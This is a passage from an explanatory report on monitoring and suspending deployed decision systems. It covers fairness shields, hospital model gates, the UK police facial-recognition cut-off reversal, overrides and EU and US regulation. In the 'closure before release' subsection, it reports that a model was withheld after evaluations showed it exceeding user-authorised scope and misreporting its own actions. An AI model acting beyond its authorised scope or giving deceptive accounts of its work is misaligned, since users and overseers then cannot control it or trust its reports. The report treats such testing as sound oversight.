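*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) goes further than monitors, which only warn. Its shield changes individual decisions so that the gap between groups is within a limit at the end of a fixed batch, such as 100 applicants. For each applicant, the shield receives the group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for overruling it, then outputs the final decision.

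The shield plans by working backwards from the end of the batch. A finished batch costs nothing if its gap is within the limit and infinitely much if it isn't. Before that, the expected cost $v$ of a history $h$ is

$$v(h) = \sum_x \theta(x)\,\min\{\,v(h,\text{keep}),\ v(h,\text{overrule}) + c\,\}$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the next applicant is of type $x$ and $c$ is the cost of overruling the model. For a limit on selection rates, the software needs only four counts, the people seen and the people accepted in each group. Calculating a shield for 100 applicants took about a second.

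Cano and colleagues tested shields on income, credit, marketing and reoffending data, with limits between 5 and 20 points. Without a shield, the models broke the limit on selection rates in 44% of batches and the limit on equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified people only, in 65%. With a shield, they never broke either limit.

The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the metric. When the gap in selection rates was limited to ten points, the average loss was below 9% for every dataset and model. For equal opportunity, the average loss ranged from about 2% to 60%, and a model at the top of that range is right less than half the time. One probable reason is that the shield has to guarantee the limit before it has data on which applicants are truly qualified.

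A hard guarantee can also force strange behaviour. Suppose the first 99 applicants all come from one group and the last from the other. The second group's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%. To keep the two rates within ten points, the shield must have accepted at most 10% or at least 90% of the first group. It can always satisfy the limit by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone.

Nor does a fair result in every batch make the total fair. A construction in the same paper gives this example:

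| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 applicants | 1 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 9 points |
| Next 100 applicants | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 9 points |
| All 200 applicants | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 points |

Each of the two batches passes a ten-point limit, but an auditor checking them together would find that the system accepted 90% of one group and 10% of the other. To prevent this, a version called the Dynamic shield recalculates its plan at the start of every batch using the whole history. It met the limit in all test runs.

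Small groups also make fairness limits hard to enforce. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes some shields that fail open. When too few members of one group have appeared to make the limit achievable, these shields "give up" and let every decision through until the next batch. One type needs at least ten people from each group per batch to enforce a ten-point limit. In the bank-marketing data, the smaller age group made up 2.6% of customers, or about one person in a batch of 50, so that shield would almost never be active.

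### Energy shields

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, May 2026) proposes a gentler method that overrules decisions at random, with a probability that grows with the imbalance. In the paper's simplest setting, a website chooses between two companies' advertisements and should show each half of the time. One of the functions tested sets the probability at $4(x-0.5)^2$, where $x$ is the first company's share so far. When that share is 60%, the shield overrules 4% of the choices that favour the first company. At 70%, it overrules 16%.

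The designer sets a wider range that is tolerable in the short term and a narrower one for the long term. The main comparison used COMPAS, Adult Income (census data on who earns a high income) and German Credit. The shields had to keep the gap in selection rates within 15 points along the way, and the energy shield also aimed for 7.5 points in the long run. These are the averages over 18 combinations of dataset, group and training method, with 500 people per run:

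| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Gap at the end | Decisions changed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair (same plan for every batch) | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Dynamic (new plan for every batch) | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

The energy shield has the smallest average gap, but the older Static-Fair shield comes close with slightly fewer changed decisions. Static-Fair also ended within 7.5 points in all 18 combinations, while the energy shield exceeded that limit once, with a gap of 9.5 points between men and women in German Credit. The Dynamic shield exceeded it five times but changed only a quarter as many decisions, so it looks like the better choice for an organisation that needs only to stay within 15 points. The comparison doesn't report how many of the changed decisions had been correct.

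For two groups of equal size, a tolerated gap of 15 points and a long-run target of zero, the published formula gives no guarantee at 500 decisions. It takes about 10,500 decisions to guarantee that the chance of the gap being outside the tolerated range at a given moment is below 5%. The formula also applies only if the gap without the shield is already inside that range. Cano and colleagues describe the formula as conservative and calculate the early probabilities exactly when they design a shield.

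If the underlying rates change unpredictably, the long-run guarantee weakens. With the function above, the first company's share is then guaranteed only to end up between 25% and 75%.

All of these guarantees start after a burn-in period, so people who apply during it aren't guaranteed balance. The burn-in is needed because early averages fluctuate. After four applicants, for example, an acceptance rate must be a multiple of 25%, so it can't lie between 60% and 70%.

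A shield also leaves the cause of the imbalance in place. In the advertising example, if the website would otherwise show one company 65% of the time, the shield has to keep changing 15% of all choices to hold the share at 50%. An organisation that uses a shield should at least set a limit on the number of changes and investigate the model when the number exceeds it.

### The person whose decision changes

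A shield can give two people with identical applications different results because they belong to different groups or because of who applied before them. With an energy shield, the result can also depend on chance. A rejected applicant could reasonably object that nothing about their own case justified changing the decision.

A shield that overrules decisions to meet a fairness metric may also be unlawful. Since 1991, for example, US law has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Overruling a hiring test's results because of applicants' race looks very much like what that law forbids.

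Defenders can reply that the original decision may have been wrong. If a model underrates one group, leaving its output alone also harms individuals because of their group, though less visibly. Cano Córdoba points out that the labels used to call a decision "correct" may themselves be biased. The designer can also penalize overruling confident recommendations more heavily than overruling borderline ones, so that most changes affect people whose cases were close.

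This reply works best when there is evidence that the model misjudges a particular group. A gap in selection rates isn't enough, because a difference in base rates can also cause one. A shield also changes decisions without checking whether the model misjudged the people affected, so it can close a gap by rejecting qualified members of the group with the higher selection rate, which helps nobody in the other group. With a sepsis model, it might suppress a correct alert for an older patient because older patients had already received too many alerts.

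Cano and colleagues suggest using the shield as a filter where a human expert makes the final decision. This restores some human judgement, but the expert would need to know which recommendations the filter had changed and why.

For most high-stakes decisions, a gate on the whole deployment seems better than a shield. When the gap crosses its limit, the organisation can send every borderline case to human review, regardless of group, and look for the cause. Shields make more sense when balance is itself the purpose, as in Cano and colleagues' example of a customer-service team in a bilingual country. The company needs enough speakers of each language, so an applicant's group is directly relevant to the job.

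### When nobody recorded the group

All the monitors and shields described above assume that each person's group is known. But people may decline to state their race or religion, and privacy or anti-discrimination rules may restrict what an organisation can ask.

Some organisations estimate group membership, for example from surnames and neighbourhoods. Errors in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller. If two groups are equally large and the estimate assigns 20% of each to the other group at random, a true gap of ten points will appear as six, so a gate with an eight-point limit will stay open. If the errors are related to the decisions, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

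Leaving out people whose group is unknown is also risky because they may differ from the rest. Suppose 30% of a group's members didn't state their group, and the system selected 20% of those who did. The group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Treating "not recorded" as a separate category at least shows whether the system handles these people differently.

A gate on aggregate metrics is easier to run with incomplete data than a shield, because a shield requires each person's group at the moment of decision, while a gate can use answers collected later in a voluntary survey. A separate team can hold those answers and pass on only the totals, so that nobody making decisions sees individual answers. The survey also needs a minimum response rate, because the gate can't detect a gap between groups if people stop answering.

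## Who closes the gate and who reopens it

Once a metric crosses its trigger limit, software can close the gate immediately, or a person can first check whether the alarm is real. Neither is always better, because checking first prolongs a real failure, while closing on a false alarm replaces a healthy system with a fallback that may be worse.

### Automatic closure or a person's confirmation

Let $q$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $p_0$ the system's normal error rate and $p_1$ its error rate after a failure. Until somebody has investigated, the expected error rate is

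$$q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

Closing at once reduces errors only if this is higher than the fallback's error rate. Take the hospital with 20 cases a day, a normal error rate of 5% and one real failure a year that doubles it. The CUSUM limits from earlier then give:

| CUSUM limit | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real | Expected error rate after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 5.6% |
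| 4 | 2.5 | 29% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 53% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 77% | 8.8% |

If the fallback is a nurse who gets 8% of cases wrong, the hospital should close the gate automatically at a limit of 6 but have a person confirm the alarm at 5 or below. If failures were more severe, and a typical one raised the error rate to 20%, the expected error rate at a limit of 4 would be about 9.3%, and automatic closure would be better at that limit too.

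With separate warning and stop levels, software can move the system to human review by itself even where suspension needs a person's confirmation. Whenever a person has to confirm, the rule needs a deadline and a default, because a busy system can't wait from Friday evening until Monday morning. (Some laws also impose a duty to suspend, whatever this arithmetic suggests.)

### When nobody owns the alarm

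Confirmation also requires someone whose job is to respond, and many hospitals don't seem to have such a person. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal or policy experts. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them. Most of the failures they recounted were discovered by chance. In one, a hospital's laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

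Interviewees tended to say that monitoring was someone else's job. A computer scientist doubted that it was a machine-learning researcher's role and thought hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed to do it. A legal expert compared relying on the physician to a football team ordering "everybody off the field except the goalie". Engineers who learn how a model works often leave for better-paid jobs, which makes the problem worse. Owens and colleagues also argue that hospitals have a reason not to monitor, since they may escape liability for harms they never knew about.

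The study is small and recruited participants through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, so we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is. But it helps explain how 79% of hospitals in the ONC survey could report evaluating or monitoring their AI. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that the early standard was to check a model once a year.

The most useful suggestion in the interviews comes from laboratory medicine. American rules require each certified hospital laboratory to appoint a director, who can delegate tasks but remains the single point of contact for testing and oversight. A gate could also have a director, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The role would have to include both the duty to read a system's alarms and the authority to suspend it.

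### Comparing the fallback with the degraded system

Whoever decides has to compare the fallback with the system as it now performs. Suppose the model's error rate has risen from 5% to 10%, but the whole increase comes from a new emergency department whose records reach the model incomplete. That department supplies 200 of every 1,000 patients, and the model gets 30% of them wrong. It still gets 5% wrong elsewhere. The number of errors per 1,000 patients is then:

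| Response | Fallback wrong in 8% of cases | Fallback wrong in 12% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | 100 | 100 |
| Suspend it everywhere | 80 | 120 |
| Suspend it in the new department only | 56 | 64 |

With the weaker fallback, full suspension adds 20 errors, even though the model has become twice as bad. Restriction helps in both columns because it removes the model only where the fallback is better. Checking error rates by department, scanner and patient group before suspending everything is therefore worthwhile if it takes hours rather than weeks. If nobody can locate the fault, full suspension is the safer choice whenever the fallback makes fewer errors than the degraded model does on average.

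The fallback should also not have the same fault that closed the gate. An older model that reads the same incomplete records will probably fail in the same department, whereas a nurse at the bedside can measure the patient's blood pressure again. But a nurse who had an 8% error rate when screening 20 patients a day may make more errors when screening 60, or after a year without using the bedside score. The hospital can check this by having staff apply the fallback to a small random sample of patients while the gate is open.

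These comparisons assume that the gate itself works, unlike the broken gates in Al Shehri's simulation, where failing closed cost more than failing open.

### Reopening

If the gate reopens as soon as the metric is back within its limit, a model that nobody has fixed can return to use. Suppose the gate closes when the model gets 15 or more of the latest 150 cases wrong and reopens when it gets fewer than 15 wrong. While the gate is closed, the model still runs but staff don't see its output, so the hospital can keep scoring it. If nothing has been fixed and the true error rate is still 10%, the model has a 46% chance of passing at any given check. It would keep going back into use and tripping the gate again, and staff would have to change how they work each time.

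A stricter condition prevents most of this flicker, just as Phan and colleagues' rover needed far more clearance to regain control than to lose it. The hospital could allow at most 20 errors in 300 new cases. An unrepaired model would then pass only 3% of the time, while a model whose error rate was back to 5% would pass 92% of the time. Collecting 300 cases takes 15 days at 20 a day. If the nurse gets 8% wrong, keeping a repaired model out of use for that long causes about nine extra errors, which seems acceptable. Staff shouldn't keep retesting a model until it passes, because each attempt gives an unrepaired model another 3% chance of passing.

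A good score isn't sufficient by itself. Before full use resumes, the person responsible should also have:

- an explanation of what went wrong and evidence that the repair addressed it, or a longer silent run if nobody found a cause;
- results for the patients on whom the model failed, since a good average can conceal them;
- a comparison with the fallback on the same recent cases.

Where alerts lead to treatment, the hospital should compare the silent results with an earlier silent run, not with live figures. The model can then return through human review before full use, and the CUSUM restarts from zero.

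### The Police National Database

British police chiefs closed and reopened something like a gate within about a month in 2024, with no condition of this kind. The Police National Database contains about 19 million custody photographs. Police search it about 25,000 times a month for faces from sources such as CCTV. The search software, a 2020 version of Cognitec's program, returns photographs whose similarity score is above a decision cut-off. Cognitec has updated the program several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

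The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned a test of this software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches the database contained a photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it didn't, so any match was false:

| Cut-off | True matches found | False matches: everyone | Black women | Black men | White women |
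|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.80, the false match rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. It was between 2.2% and 5.2% in the age groups up to 41, and 0.1% for people over 41.

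The press reported that Black women got false matches almost 100 times as often as white women, a comparison based on the 0.80 row. Black women clearly got them more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain, partly because the white women's figure seems to rest on a single false match. The test database also had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, whereas a real custody database holds many more white faces and so offers more chances to mismatch a white person. A real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so false matches are probably more common in real searches.

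A person whose old custody photograph comes back as a false match could become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The laboratory reweighted its results to reflect the people police arrest. At a cut-off of 0.70, Black women made up about 9% of the top-ranked false matches but only 1% of the arrests.

### How the cut-off went up and came down

Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) reproduces a minister's account that the Home Office received draft findings of potential bias in March 2024 and that ministers first heard in October. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from police documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Their national council ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000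 searches a month, that means about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

The complaint had some basis. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lower the true-match rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but CCTV frames are often poor, and correct matches on poor images tend to score lower. Police therefore probably lost many correct leads along with false ones. The published figures don't separate correct leads from false ones, so we can't tell whether losing the correct ones was justified.

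The council's lead for the database defended the reversal as a decision "not taken lightly", made to protect the public, according to DESIblitz. The Home Office answered in *Summary* (2025), published with the test results, that a trained operator and an investigating officer must each look at every possible match and seek other evidence. It said the police had reissued their training and guidance, and that the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It also put the share of true matches found at the operational setting at over 99%. In the laboratory's results, a share that high corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower.

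The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by then, though nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. The association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, APCC (2025), attributed the lack of known harm to luck rather than design.

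This was an audit followed by a manual change. No live measurement triggered the change, and no rule written beforehand defined what would justify undoing it. The council that raised the cut-off could also lower it. It heard from the forces that were losing leads, but the people in the photographs didn't know there was anything to object to.

A reopening rule would have required evidence that trained officers reject false matches equally well for every group, because the Home Office was counting on their review to make the lower cut-off acceptable. The laboratory didn't test this, as it expressly left officers' checks out of its evaluation. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 and, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other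 checks.

CaraComp also gives the inspectors' count of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The 74% may not cover exactly the same searches as the earlier 56%, but it does not suggest that the stricter cut-off has been restored. In March 2026 the ICO was still in discussions with the Home Office and, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), called for all forces to test routinely for bias. The replacement algorithm, once expected in 2026, will be available to forces only from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

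The same announcement proposes an independent watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. That would give the power to close the gate to a body that doesn't need the leads. But the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, says in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the plans leave open who will judge whether a given use works and is acceptable. Getting an injunction also takes longer than changing a cut-off, so the watchdog would do more good if it could approve or refuse a reversal before it took effect.

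### A closure before release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, against its own commercial interest. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

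The decision was easier because this was a release test rather than a runtime gate. No customer depended on the new model yet, whereas the police were already using the leads they stood to lose. OpenAI could also fall back on the predecessor, which had done better on the tests in question. The case shows that a company can hold back a product at a cost to itself, but it is weaker evidence of what a company would do with a model that millions of people were already using. Here too, the organisation that would lose the revenue made the decision.

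### Who may override the gate

An override can close a gate that would stay open under the metrics, or keep open a gate that should have closed. The two kinds of override should have different rules. Any clinician who sees the sepsis model behaving strangely should be able to have it suspended pending a check. With the fallback's 8% error rate, a needless day of suspension adds 0.6 errors at 20 cases a day, so the hospital can tolerate a few unnecessary suspensions.

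Keeping a system running after a trigger is riskier, because the people who ask for this override are usually those whose work a closure would disrupt, while the errors harm somebody else. A senior person outside the department that relies on the system should make the decision, and the override should expire after a few days unless that person renews it. An override can be justified, for example if the nurse is ill or staff have traced the alarm to a change in diagnostic codes. Banning overrides would also encourage people to get around the gate in less visible ways, such as adjusting the trigger limit or the decision cut-off. Either change should count as an override if somebody makes it while an alarm is open.

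The record of an override needs the name of the person who made it, the time, the metric and its limit, the reason, the expiry date and an estimate of the harm. For example, if the degraded model gets 10% of cases wrong and the fallback gets 8% wrong, an override adds 0.4 errors a day at 20 cases a day and 40 errors a day at 2,000. When the labels arrive, somebody should add whether the override was right. One model may produce only a few overrides a year, but a hospital with 30 models can pool them. The limits are too tight if most of the overrides were right, and the wrong person has the power to override if most were not.

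Police records fall well short of this. CaraComp reports that the inspectors found forces did not always log their use of face recognition, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator asked in August 2026 for clear senior oversight of staff who use the technology.

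A proper entry for the 2024 reversal would have given the restored cut-off, the false match rate for each group at that setting, the number of leads regained and a review date, and the regulator would have received a copy. Instead, the public learned of the reversal more than a year later, from documents journalists had seen. Even then, the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which cut-off was in use.

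## What the law requires when a system degrades

An organisation that loses leads, revenue or staff time when its gate closes has a reason to keep it open, but a legal duty can outweigh that. The strength of the duty depends on whether the law requires someone to monitor the system in use, set a limit in advance and suspend the system when it degrades, and on who checks compliance. The European Union, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the White House budget office and the American bank supervisors differ on all four points. None prescribes a general numerical limit for live performance or an automatic shutoff.

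### Europe has postponed its main duties

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare decisions and much police work. Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices. AI in a product covered by these laws is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

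The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. It moved the start to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028 for Annex I products, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready.

In December 2026, therefore, the Act does not yet oblige a hospital or employer to suspend a failing high-risk system. The Omnibus left the articles on monitoring after sale and on incident reports at their original date, so they have formally applied since August. They probably have little effect so far, because the Act exempts high-risk systems released before the new dates until somebody significantly changes their design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.)

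That exemption is poorly suited to drift, which leaves a system's design unchanged. A hiring model first sold in November 2027, and every later copy of it, could remain exempt while deteriorating for years as the applicants change. Retraining the model to repair the damage might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once, which could give the vendor a reason to leave it alone.

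### What the AI Act will require

The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to ignore or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar control. A person must therefore be able to close a gate, but the article doesn't require one that closes automatically. Stopping a sepsis alert safely also requires a fallback.

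Article 26 contains the duty closest to a mandatory gate. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. The Act uses the EU product-safety definition of risk, which is potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A hospital whose model's error rate has risen from 5% to 10% must decide for itself whether the increase meets that definition.

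Article 26 doesn't mention the quality of the fallback, so the duty to suspend might apply even where the fallback makes more errors than the degraded model. The hospital could argue that a degraded model presents no unacceptable risk if it is still better than the fallback, but having a good fallback would be safer than depending on that argument.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a system before release against metrics and thresholds they have already defined, and Article 15 requires them to state its accuracy in the instructions. Neither article turns those figures into a trigger limit for live use. A deployer can set one by checking the stated accuracy on local cases and subtracting a margin.

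Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a model like Pennsylvania's, because the logs could be deleted a few days after the last labels arrive.

Under a separate duty in Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A fall in accuracy triggers this duty only if it takes the system below what the Act requires.

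Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data from live use throughout the system's lifetime, under a written plan. The Commission originally had the power to impose a standard template for these plans, but the Omnibus replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. This lets providers fit the plan to their product, but it also removes one obvious place to set a binding metric, limit and response.

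### Incident reports arrive late for a gate

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, so in an ordinary case official action could come 22 days after the provider became aware of the incident. Over those 22 days, a rise of five percentage points in the error rate would cause 22 extra errors at 20 decisions a day, or 2,200 at 2,000 a day.

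Most statistical failures would never trigger this reporting deadline. When a sepsis model's false negative rate rises from 38% to 48%, each missed patient looks like the patients it missed before. Someone has to calculate the rate to see the failure, so incident reports can't replace a monitored metric.

Article 73 also prohibits the provider from investigating an incident in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. A gate can suspend a model without damaging the evidence, but automatic retraining that overwrites the old version could destroy it. The gate should therefore save the model, its settings and the recent data before any repair begins.

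The Act gave the European Commission until August 2, 2025 to issue guidance on these reports. The Commission published a draft for consultation on September 26, 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### A new legal basis for fairness data

The new Article 4a in the European Union's Omnibus already helps organisations that want a gate on fairness metrics. It lets deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

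These conditions suit an investigation better than a gate, which needs data continuously to check whether the bias has returned. An organisation would probably have to justify keeping the data long enough to cover each measurement window. The article also creates no duty to look for bias, so a deployer that prefers not to know can choose not to collect the data.

### The FDA controls changes more closely than deterioration

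In the United States, FDA rules mainly bind medical device manufacturers. Federal law exempts some software that supports a clinician's decision, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation, so the rules do not apply to some hospital prediction tools.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If a retrained model passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

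Such a plan can shorten the time between closing a gate and reopening it, because a manufacturer that finds drift can release a repaired model sooner. But the plan is optional, and its criteria apply to the new version. This arrangement does not require the old version to stop when its performance falls below a set level.

Manufacturers must handle complaints and, usually within 30 days, report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. The FDA can order follow-up studies of certain devices, or a recall when serious harm is likely. These powers have the same weakness as the European incident reports when a model's errors gradually become more frequent.

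In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked about suitable metrics, data sources, and what should trigger further assessment. The request imposed no duties, and even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

In June 2025, before that request, Dolin and colleagues cited the finding that 9% of registered AI tools had a surveillance plan. They add that the FDA's guidelines for medical software already emphasised prospective, statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. The low figure therefore suggests that a recommendation alone had little effect, although some manufacturers without a plan may still monitor their products well.

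Dolin and colleagues let the user set the largest acceptable drop in performance, which should be based on what would matter clinically. The FDA hasn't set a general value either, and a single value for every device would make little sense. The FDA could still require each manufacturer to state its own.

### Federal agencies had a deadline in April 2026

The US government has stricter rules for its own AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them for harm and changes in performance, train the staff who run them, and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies must also ensure that the systems have human oversight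 and a suitable fail-safe.

If a high-impact system isn't performing at an appropriate level, the memorandum requires the agency to have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the agency can't adequately reduce the risk, it must safely stop using the system. These requirements create a duty to close the gate and, unlike Article 26, also address what happens until the system complies. But the memorandum leaves each agency to choose the metric and limit that define "appropriate" performance.

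Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put these practices in place. A system could remain in use after that date if its agency judged that it complied, decided that it wasn't high-impact, or granted a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report waivers to the budget office and review them every year.

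The fact that the deadline has passed therefore doesn't show that any agency switched anything off. To find out, an outsider would have to compare each agency's public list of AI uses from before and after the deadline, and check its waivers. Agencies decide whether the strict rules cover their own systems, much as employers do under New York City's Local Law 144.

### Bank supervisors have loosened their guidance

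For 15 years, SR 11-7 was American banks' standard guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank supervisors replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents withdrawn that day, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

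The new guidance comes closer than the other three regimes to describing a trigger limit. Under it, banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and it refers to the bank's own "established performance thresholds". When errors persistently fall outside those thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Another option is an overlay, a correction that staff apply to the model's output. The guidance doesn't list suspension as an option, but it does suggest limiting a model's use when a bank has to run it before validating it.

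It also sets a useful standard for the people who check models. They should have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Many hospitals could apply the same standard to whoever is responsible for a gate. Banks should also monitor the models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

But the Federal Reserve states that this guidance isn't enforceable and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies it to every institution the agency supervises.

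The supervisors left generative AI and AI agents outside its scope because they consider them new and quickly changing. It covers a bank's conventional credit model but may not cover an agent that gathers documents and recommends a loan. The supervisors expect the bank's own risk management to cover the systems left out. KPMG (2026) reports that the supervisors also plan a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

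### Writing the number yourself

These rules let each organisation set its own limit. A hospital with a written limit can show when it had "reason to consider" that its system presented a risk. If the metric crosses that limit and the hospital keeps using the system, the document becomes evidence against it. A duty that starts when an organisation knows of a risk rewards those that don't measure, as Owens and colleagues argue about liability.

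A requirement to choose and record a limit would remove much of that advantage without setting the same limit for every system. Regulators can also intervene without a preset limit, as California did when it restricted Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026, but they first have to learn of the problem.

| Regime | Must somebody monitor the system in use? | Must they set a limit in advance? | Must anyone suspend it when it degrades? | Who checks? |
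|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, both provider and deployer | Only for tests before release | Yes, the deployer, if it has reason to see an unacceptable risk. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| FDA device rules | Complaints and serious incidents, yes. Live accuracy, only for some devices | No general rule. An optional change plan sets criteria for updates | No general duty tied to a metric. The FDA can order a recall | The FDA |
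| Memorandum M-25-21 (federal agencies) | Yes, for high-impact AI | No | Yes, if the agency can't adequately reduce the risk | The agency itself, which reports to the budget office |
| Bank guidance SR 26-2 | Recommended | Recommended, at a level the bank chooses | No | The bank's own reviewers. Supervisors act only on unsafe practices or breaches of law |

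## Whether gates have caught real failures

The best test of a gate would take a large group of similar AI systems, give half of them a working gate at random, and compare the harm in the two halves. None of the cases below meets that standard. They differ mainly in what set off the closure and in how well we can judge its effect:

| Case | What set off the closure | Who or what acted | Evidence about its effect |
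|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground-collision system, since 2014 | A live measurement crossed a preset limit | Software | Strong evidence of lives saved |
| China's stock-market circuit breaker, 2016 | A live measurement crossed a preset limit | Exchanges, under a fixed rule | Disputed, possibly harmful |
| Waymo's driverless cars on freeways, 2026 | Incidents | A company committee, then the state of California | No injuries before or after to compare |
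| Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan, 2020 | Complaints from nurses | The hospital | Unknown |
| Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot, 2023 | A review at the end of a trial | The city | Unknown |

The change to the Police National Database's cut-off belongs near the bottom of this table because it followed an audit. Replays of old records, such as those of Pennsylvania's mortality model, and simulations, such as Al Shehri's, are even weaker evidence. They can show that a gate would have closed, but not what staff would have done next or whether anyone would have been better off.

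### The F-16's ground-collision system

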